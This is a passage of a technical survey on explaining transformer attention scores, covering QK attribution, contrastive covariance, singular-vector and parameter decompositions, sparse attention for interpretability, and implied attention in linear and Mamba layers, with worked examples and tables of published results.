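where $g_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_{im}$ is how active that feature is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} f_{im}\, f_{jn}\; g_m^T W_{QK}\, g_n \; + \; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

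Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and is large only if both features are active and the head's QK circuit links them. Suppose two features are active at each position, and the last factor, including the division by $\sqrt{d}$, has the values in the fourth column.

| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Link in the QK circuit | Contribution |
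|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a name | First name | 2 × 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Expects a name | Capital letter | 2 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sadness | First name | 1 × 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness | Capital letter | 1 × 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score | | | | 3.0 |

Removing "expects a name" would lower the score by 3.2, and removing "first name" would lower it by 3.0. These drops add up to 6.2, more than the total score of 3.0, because both include the interaction between the two features. QK attribution counts this interaction once by assigning it to the pair.

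With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For this, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which divide an edge of the graph among the heads that carried it. The loading of a head on the edge from feature $m$ at position $j$ to feature $n$ at position $i$ in the next layer is

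$$f_{jm}\, f_{in}\, \left(g_n^T W_{OV}\, g_m\right) a_{ij}$$

This works only if the two features are one layer apart. Over longer distances, information can pass through many different sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, five layers allow 17⁵ routes, or about 1.4 million. The researchers therefore replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. But attributions through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the text in question.

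### How the model finds "Sally"

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the standard account of induction heads predicts two steps, and Kamath and colleagues found both. In the first, a group of heads attends from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from "first name" features at the query and "title preceding name" features at the key, which are also active on words like "Mr". These heads add the information that "Sally" is the name of an aunt.

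In the later step, other heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The QK attributions suggest that these heads combine a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. The match is therefore partly between categories, not only between identical tokens.

To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The OV circuits still received the original vector. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that these features direct the attention. The intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that self-repair by later heads had hidden part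 of the effect.

Several matches can add to one score independently, so naming only one would leave part of the score unexplained. If the text has "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after Mary" features at the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions interact with each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little.

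### Multiple-choice answers and opposites

For the question about World War II, the heads that carry the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Part of the score comes from the query's bias term, which is the same for every text, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Query features that signal a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, in some tests also adding them to option A or C, and report that the model's responses supported the mechanism.

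This explanation leaves open what marked 1945 as correct, which must have happened earlier. The graph suggests that features for the end of the war, on both the question and the year, produce the mark. The researchers could not trace the mark further because the inputs from other tokens were mostly reconstruction errors.

The result was clearer for the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), which the model completes with "grand". A limited group of heads turns "small" into "large", and their scores depend on "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

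Kamath and colleagues warn that the names they give heads describe only what those heads do on one prompt. HeadVis later confirmed that a head's behaviour on ordinary text can be much broader.

### Yellow and red bananas

The model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. One might expect it to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads check the pair directly:

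- **Concordance heads** attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and their output activates a feature for plausible properties.
- **Discordance heads** attend from the colour to "banana" if the two do not fit, and their output activates a feature for discordant statements.

Together, "yellow" and "banana" raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" do the opposite. Later layers turn the resulting features into "Yes" or "No".

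A graph with frozen attention patterns could not explain this result. The features at "banana" that feed into the answer are much the same in both prompts, and their differences don't clearly explain why the answers differ. The heads that carry the information change between the prompts, depending on the attention scores.

In the yellow prompt, the researchers added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, only in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, possibly because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, so a single failure is enough to reject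 it.

The same heads help the model judge whether "18+5=23" is correct. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by 5 interacts with the "5" in the sum, which raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. If the sum contains a 6 instead, these effects reverse. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the correct total. The interventions make the banana circuit one of the best-supported explanations of an attention pattern in a large model. But the evidence comes from a few chosen prompts, and the researchers don't yet know which other properties the heads can check.

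### Competing tokens

QK attribution explains the score a head gives one token, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The method can provide attributions for those scores too, including negative attributions, but researchers have to search through them by hand.

For any two tokens, the comparison is exact, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their scores, which is

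$$s_{ij} - s_{im} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_m)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A feature that is equally active at both keys cancels out when their scores are compared, even if it contributes a lot to each score. If a head attends to "Sally" and not to another name, its general preference for names cannot be the reason.

When a token has many competitors, one can subtract the average of their scores from its own. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses this measure, called relative attention. In the three-token example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give relative attentions of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Any token with more than an equal share of the weight has positive relative attention. Relative attention splits into a sum in the same way as a score does.

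However, an average can hide one strong competitor. Suppose a token scores 5 and has 100 competitors. If they all score 0.1, its weight is 0.57. If one of them scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is still 0.1 and the relative attention is still 4.9, but the token's weight is only 0.007.

#### Rules that include distractors

Competition also matters when people try to state in words what a head responds to. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head, and then looked for the pairs of query and key features that activate each output feature. They describe three kinds of rule:

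- **Skip-gram rules** activate an output feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "If" and later "then".
- **Absence rules** suppress an output feature when a distractor is present. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from the other tokens, and the feature becomes weaker.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often a word occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

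Someone who looks only at examples that strongly activate a feature will easily miss an absence rule, because those examples usually lack the distractor. Friedman and colleagues tested the distractor's effect by adding copies of it to the beginning of texts. The more copies they added, the weaker the output feature became.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict fairly well whether most features were active. The predictions were worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. The test was relatively easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that did not activate it at all. The search also assumed that the feature that attracts attention is the one the head passes on. This assumption does not hold for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position but passes on the token's meaning.

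### Contrastive covariance

QK attribution depends on the quality of its sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use sparse autoencoders. A person chooses a feature, and the method finds where a head's queries and keys represent it.

For each query $q$, the researchers take a key $k_+$ that matches the query on the chosen feature and a key $k_-$ that does not. The two keys agree on everything else. The product $qk^T$ is a table that multiplies every component of the query by every component of the key. They average this table over many examples of each kind and subtract:

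$$\Delta C = E\left[q\,k_+^T\right] - E\left[q\,k_-^T\right]$$

To see why this isolates the feature, suppose queries and keys depend on two features, so that $q = B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2$ and $k = A_1 z_1' + A_2 z_2'$. The vectors $z$ are the values of the features, and the matrices describe how the head represents them. Multiplying out $qk^T$ gives four terms. The two terms that mix different features average to zero if the features are independent and have mean zero. The term for the second feature is the same for both kinds of key, so it cancels. This leaves

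$$\Delta C = B_1 \left(E\left[z_1 z_1^T\right] - E\left[z_1 z_1'^T\right]\right) A_1^T$$

where $z_1'$ is now the value in the mismatched key.

In the simplest case, each feature is either 1 or −1, and the query and key are just $(z_1, z_2)$ and $(z_1', z_2')$. The average tables for matched and mismatched keys, and their difference, are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

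The head compares the first feature through the only nonzero entry, which links the first component of the query to the first component of the key.

The feature may occupy several directions. A singular value decomposition finds them by writing $\Delta C$ as a sum of pairs, each with a query direction, a key direction and a strength called a singular value. The number of singular values needed to account for 99 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the feature occupies.

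#### A test with known features

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task whose features they knew. Each of 16 positions contained two hidden features and one of ten labels. The query contained the two features of one position, represented differently, and the head had to find that position and return its label.

The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each feature if the two together fitted into the head's 8 or 16 components. One feature consisted of three values that could each be 1 or −1, and its eight combinations formed the corners of a cube along the recovered directions. Swapping both features between two keys along these directions moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping along random directions had a much smaller effect.

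When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition, meaning that they shared dimensions, and the method recovered the wrong numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it could split one of the chosen features into independent parts, so a feature that a person defines may not be the unit the model uses. How often heads in large language models use superposition is unknown.

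#### Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They began with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping the category directions between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved attention from one to the other and was much more effective than swapping five random directions. The swap did not move all the attention, so these heads must also use other features.

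The next experiment used prompts that placed nine objects in lettered boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then asked about one object. Earlier research had suggested that models can find the box using either the object's place in the order, such as second, or its identity. The method found both in the same heads. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

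The recovered directions also split a score into parts for order, identity and everything else. In one example, order raised the score of a wrong box and identity raised the score of another, which would be hard to notice after the softmax. A substantial part of the scores remained unexplained. The split also depends on which feature one removes first if the features' directions overlap.

Like the HeadVis experiments, these tests are good evidence of why the heads attend where they do, but not of how much the models' answers depend on those heads.

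### Directions in the weights

A singular value decomposition can also be applied to the QK circuit itself, which requires no chosen feature. It gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k t_k^T, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(t_k \cdot x_j)$$

The number of terms is at most the number of components in a query, so a head whose queries have 64 components needs at most 64 terms instead of about 10,000 pairs of features. This split is always exact, but it helps explain the score only if the singular vectors $u_k$ and $t_k$ correspond to features.

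Franco and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the singular vectors of a head's query-key matrix align with the features that determine its attention. If a head should attend only when one particular feature is in the query and another is in the key, training produces a matrix with a single pair of singular vectors. These point exactly along the two features if all the features are spread evenly over the available directions. In simulations with 20 pairs of relevant features, every pair aligned with its own singular vectors. Alignment was still good when the features were about as unevenly spread as in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75.

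Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features cause a head to attend to a token, then a few terms should account for most of the head's relative attention to that token. In Pythia 160M, one to four terms were typically enough to do so for the heads involved in indirect object identification, and the number fell during training. The terms often had small singular values, so a few dominant directions alone do not explain the result. The result disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random.

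This is good evidence that the directions are special, but it does not show what they represent. The count can also be misleading, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2 and the first term alone reaches it, so the count is 1 even though the other terms are also large.

Researchers can also infer the role of known features from the model's weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated the score between every pair of features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B in each head of the next layer, within each model. They then applied a softmax, as if each feature were a token. Some features gave more than 95 per cent of their simulated attention to ten others, and some received a large share from several features.

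Liu and Deng checked these predictions on real text by removing the features. Removing a feature with focused attention changed the weights in the relevant head 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature without this property. For features that attracted attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. These features therefore do direct attention, although the ratios do not show how much attention moved. The simulation is also unrealistic in that a real token has many active features at once.

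### Splitting the matrices and including position

With rotary position encoding, the link between two features depends on the distance between their tokens, and the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance. There is then no single QK circuit but a different one for each distance, so a pair of features can raise the score between neighbouring tokens and lower it between distant ones. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of "Aunt Sally". If a text contained several titles and names, "Sally" would have to attend to the nearest title, and a match between "first name" and "title" features alone could not achieve that.

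*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) includes the rotation in its analysis. It splits a model's weight matrices, instead of its internal vectors, into simple parts called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training selects subcomponents that add up to the original matrix, with only a few needed for any one text. Removing any combination of the others, even one chosen by an adversary, must not change the output.

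If the query matrix is a sum of subcomponents $w_c r_c^T$ and the key matrix a sum of subcomponents $w'_{c'} r_{c'}'^T$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (r_c \cdot x_i)\left(w_c^T R_{i-j}\, w'_{c'}\right)(r'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The middle factor shows how strongly two subcomponents interact at each distance, whatever the text.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In its second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on nearly every token and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no clear effect. The behaviour of a previous-token head is therefore spread over several heads. This is some evidence that heads share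 functions, but it is not the kind of example Luger and colleagues were looking for, because attention to the previous token is also easy to recognise in a single head.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and how far back those boundaries are varies by head.

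A more selective query subcomponent is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", mainly in a single head. The query subcomponent usually matters only if one of those words came earlier, because a query without a matching key has little effect on attention. The interaction sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

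### What remains unexplained

The methods differ in what researchers must have before they can explain a score, and in the size of the models they have reached.

| Method | What it splits the score into | What it requires | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Pairs of features | Sparse autoencoders for every layer | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Extracted rules | Pairs of features | Sparse autoencoders before and after each head | GPT-2 small |
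| Contrastive covariance | Chosen features and a remainder | A person's choice of features | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B |
| Singular vectors | Pairs of directions | The model's weights | GPT-2, Pythia 160M |
| Parameter decomposition | Pairs of subcomponents | A trained decomposition of the weights | A model with 67 million parameters |

Contrastive covariance can confirm that a head uses a feature someone has already thought of, but it cannot find an unexpected one. The other methods can find terms that nobody specified, but people still have to interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues note that these interpretations are usually much coarser than what the features respond to.

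Reconstruction errors also limit methods that use sparse autoencoders or transcoders. An error can contribute to a score, but it has no interpretation, and an attribution graph cannot trace it back to earlier features. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. They regard even the circuits they found as a partial account of the model's computation.

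## Does sparser attention make a model easier to interpret?

The methods described so far analyse a model as it is, but another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Softmax gives every available token a positive weight, so a single head has about 500,000 connections in a text of 1,000 tokens. If most of the weights were exactly zero, an analyst could ignore those connections, and a heat map would show every token that the head received anything from.

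### An early objection

Early sparse models replaced the softmax with functions such as sparsemax (entmax with $\alpha = 2$), which turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0. Supporters hoped this would let them trace a decision to a few words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, objected that attention layers usually weight a model's internal vectors, which already contain information from many words.

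They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers on three of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks and compared the attention weights with gradients, again using Kendall's τ. They made this comparison once for the input words and once for the hidden vectors that the attention layer receives.

| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden vectors, softmax | Hidden vectors, sparsemax |
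|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse weights matched the importance of the hidden vectors very closely in the BiLSTMs. This match is partly automatic, because a vector with zero weight doesn't affect the prediction and so has zero gradient. Agreement with the importance of the words fell in four of the six comparisons and rose clearly in only one.

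Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the influence on each hidden vector was spread over the words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so identifying a few important vectors did not identify a few important words.

They suggested that sparse attention might even encourage the encoder to mix words more. The evidence for this is weak, since importance was slightly less spread out across words with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. They also reported that importance spread over more words as they increased the sparsity setting, but the correlations they give are negative, which would mean the opposite. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that one sparse layer identifies the influential words, but little reason to think that sparsity makes attention a worse guide in general.

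### Making every layer sparse

The encoders in that study could mix words freely before the attention layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead made the heads in every layer of a trained language model sparse, which restricts the mixing itself. They gave each connection a gate $m_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$o_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(m_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

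Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In the three-token example, gates with dot products of 4, 2 and 0 are open with probabilities 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50.

The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights need not sum to one, and a head outputs nothing if all its gates close. Each gate depends on the dot product itself, so an open gate, unlike a softmax weight, indicates how good a match is. If all three dot products fell by 10, the gates would almost certainly close.

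Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l E[\text{open gates in layer } l] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

To enforce the limit, Draye and colleagues add $\lambda(\text{loss} - \tau)$ to the quantity that training minimises. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target $\tau$ and falls when it is below, so training keeps closing gates until the model's predictions worsen enough to push the loss above $\tau$.

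| Model | Tokens per text | Loss before | Target | Loss after | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss stays nearly constant, although OLMo's increase amounts to about 5 per cent higher perplexity. In GPT-2, 0.22 per cent is between 5 and 9 connections per head, depending on whether the total includes causally masked entries. Most positions in a typical head therefore receive no attention.

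Tests on short texts don't show whether such sparsity works when a model has to find something far away. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse and an ordinary version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its connections and found a hidden sentence in 91.9 per cent of cases, compared with 91.8 per cent for the ordinary one.

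Attention sinks also became much weaker. In the sparse GPT-2, heads attended to the first token mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from the sixth layer on. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that heads rely less on sinks when a gate can switch the heads off.

### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues tested whether the sparse models were easier to explain by counting the heads and connections needed to account for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the correct answer. They ranked the heads and connections by the effect of patching each one, then kept only the highest-ranked. On a copying task, GPT-2 needed 61 heads and its sparse version needed 9, most of them recognisable as induction heads. On tasks such as indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

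Part of this reduction follows from the training, because a connection with a closed gate cannot belong to a circuit. On ordinary text, training left only one in 230 to 450 connections, a larger reduction than in any of the circuits. The remaining connections are therefore more likely to matter for a given task, but the counts alone don't show that a person can understand them.

A case study by Draye and colleagues addresses that more directly. They built attribution graphs for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". In the ordinary model, more than 40 heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer. In the sparse model, five heads did, and all five attended from the last position to "large". With so few heads, they could apply the idea behind QK attribution to each one. Features for "opposite" and "large" raised the attention scores through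 the keys, and features for quotation marks and brackets raised them through the queries.

Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar prompt. The results agree only partly, because in Claude Haiku 3.5 the "opposite" features acted through the queries. The sparse model still cut the analysis time for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

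### Is it still the same computation?

A sparse model that makes the same predictions as the original may arrive at them differently. Draye and colleagues found that the sparse and ordinary GPT-2 shared 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads on two tasks. Individual connections in corresponding heads overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads.

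Making the model sparse therefore does more than remove its unimportant connections. Draye and colleagues say they never meant to preserve the original circuits, which they regard as needlessly spread out. Someone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 gave an answer can therefore take a hypothesis from the sparse version, but still has to test it on the original. Pruthi and colleagues had already shown with their manipulated models that models with similar accuracy can reason differently.

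The problem disappears if people use the sparse model itself, since its circuits then produce the answers. But the method requires additional training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as its main limitation. For OLMo, this training took 14 days on a single graphics processor.

### Sparse masks for analysing long texts

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) uses sparsity, without retraining the model, to make it feasible to analyse long texts. One head's attention pattern for 100,000 tokens takes up 20 gigabytes, and a model has hundreds of heads.

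*Stream* groups tokens into blocks of, for example, 32 and looks for the $k$ blocks that best match each block of queries. It divides the text into $k$ stretches, cuts each in half, keeps the $k$ most promising halves and repeats until only single blocks remain. Because it judges each half by one block, it can miss a relevant block elsewhere in that half. The researchers then search for the smallest $k$ for which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

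In a small reasoning model working on mathematics problems, this removed 97 to 99 per cent of the connections. The blocks that received the most attention often contained the problem statement or the final answer, which Rosser and colleagues attribute partly to attention sinks and to a tendency to attend to nearby text. The heads that picked out such blocks also varied with text length, so they need more research before anyone relies on them.

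In a second experiment, Gemma 3 1B had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The method removed 90 to 96 per cent of the connections. For a text of 1,000 tokens, retrieval succeeded with $k = 6$ and failed with $k = 3$. Subtracting the smaller mask from the larger one left the connections that accounted for this difference, which formed two routes from the fact to the output.

Unlike Draye and colleagues' models, this model keeps its original parameters, but it can still compute its answer differently once most connections are removed. The two-token test shows that the remaining connections are enough for a short stretch of output, but not that the full model relied on them. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims and note that the method ignores the MLP layers and the residual stream.

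### Sparsity for speed

Many current long-context models use sparse attention to save computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight language model, describes a small component called a lightning indexer that scores all earlier tokens for each query. The attention heads use only the highest-scoring tokens. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the model keeps 2,048 tokens per query, and the indexer is first trained to match the layer's full attention weights, combined over its heads.

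This kind of sparsity simplifies an explanation much less. With 100,000 tokens available, the selection removes 98 per cent of the connections but still leaves 2,048 for each query in each head, whereas a position in the sparse OLMo has one or two per head on average. If a text has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the selection removes nothing.

A fixed $k$ also makes every head keep the same number of weights, even if some heads need more than others. Draye and colleagues consider this the main reason top-$k$ selection is unsuitable for interpretation. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using entmax to select a variable number of blocks. The model matched the accuracy of full attention at 75 per cent sparsity, but it was designed for speed and applies an ordinary softmax within the selected blocks.

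Selection also makes a weight of zero ambiguous. The token may be irrelevant to the head, or the indexer may have excluded it before the head could score it. QK attribution explains only the head's own scores, so an analyst would have to study the indexer separately.

In newer models, a single weight may cover several tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the keys and values of several tokens into one entry and then select among these entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each, and another 20 read a store compressed 128 to 1. A heat map over words for those 20 layers would have to divide each weight among 128 tokens, and the weight gives no basis for dividing it.

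Methods designed for speed usually try to stay close to full attention. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (Raza, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection method that retains 88.1 per cent of the original attention weight. Retaining most of the weight doesn't guarantee that each piece of text keeps its influence. In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted short passages into long prompts and measured how far a single misleading word moved a model towards a wrong answer. They subtracted the word's effect under full attention, so a positive result means that sparsity made the word more influential.

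| Model and task | 25% compression | 75% compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, retrieval | −0.31 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B, checking scientific claims | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | −0.73 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking scientific claims | −0.53 | −0.29 |

Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so a benchmark score may hide them. The effect sizes are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers changed which blocks were visible in the sparse test but changed the text itself in the full-attention test. Ren and colleagues did not use attention weights to measure influence, partly because removing blocks changes the weights of the remaining blocks.

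### Attention maps without softmax

Some models replace many of their softmax layers. Kimi K3 mostly uses linear attention, so a display of its softmax weights covers only about a quarter of its layers. The other layers don't compute a table of weights.

One can still reconstruct such a table. In the simplest form of linear attention, the implied weight of token $j$ is the product $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$. This weight can exceed one, and it can be negative if $\phi$ produces negative numbers. If $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, the weights in the three-token example are the dot products themselves, 4, 2 and 0, which can't be read as shares of a total.

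Ali, Zimerman and Wolf did the same for state-space layers in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024). Mamba is a recurrent architecture that updates a hidden state $h$ at each token. For one component of the input, called a channel, the layer computes

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

where $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$ depend on the text. Substituting each state into the next gives the output as a weighted sum of all the inputs so far:

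$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{a}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{a}_{ij} = C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

In this formula, $C_i$ acts like a query and $B_j$ like a key. The product of the $A$ matrices determines how much of token $j$'s contribution remains at position $i$.

Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and $A$ is 0.9 at every token. The fourth token's implied weights on the first four tokens are then 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If $A$ drops to 0.1 at the third token, they become 0.081, 0.09, 0.9 and 1. The drop divides the weights on the tokens before the third by nine and leaves the others unchanged. In a softmax head, by contrast, a high score for one token lowers the weights on all the others, wherever they are.

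Ali and colleagues applied attention rollout and a gradient-based method to these implied matrices. In image models, the resulting maps were roughly as good as those from transformers. However, Mamba has many more matrices to examine because every channel has its own. The smallest published Mamba language model has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each, or 36,864 matrices, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention patterns.

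The formula also covers only the recurrent part of a Mamba layer. A later paper by the same researchers, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024), adds the layer's convolution and gate, and extends the approach to other recurrent architectures such as RWKV and Griffin.

An implied matrix reproduces a layer's output exactly, but only for the text it was computed on, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ change with the input. Like a frozen attention pattern, it shows how much of each token reached a position, but not why the layer kept one token and erased another. Explaining that requires examining how the model computed $A$, $B$ and $C$.
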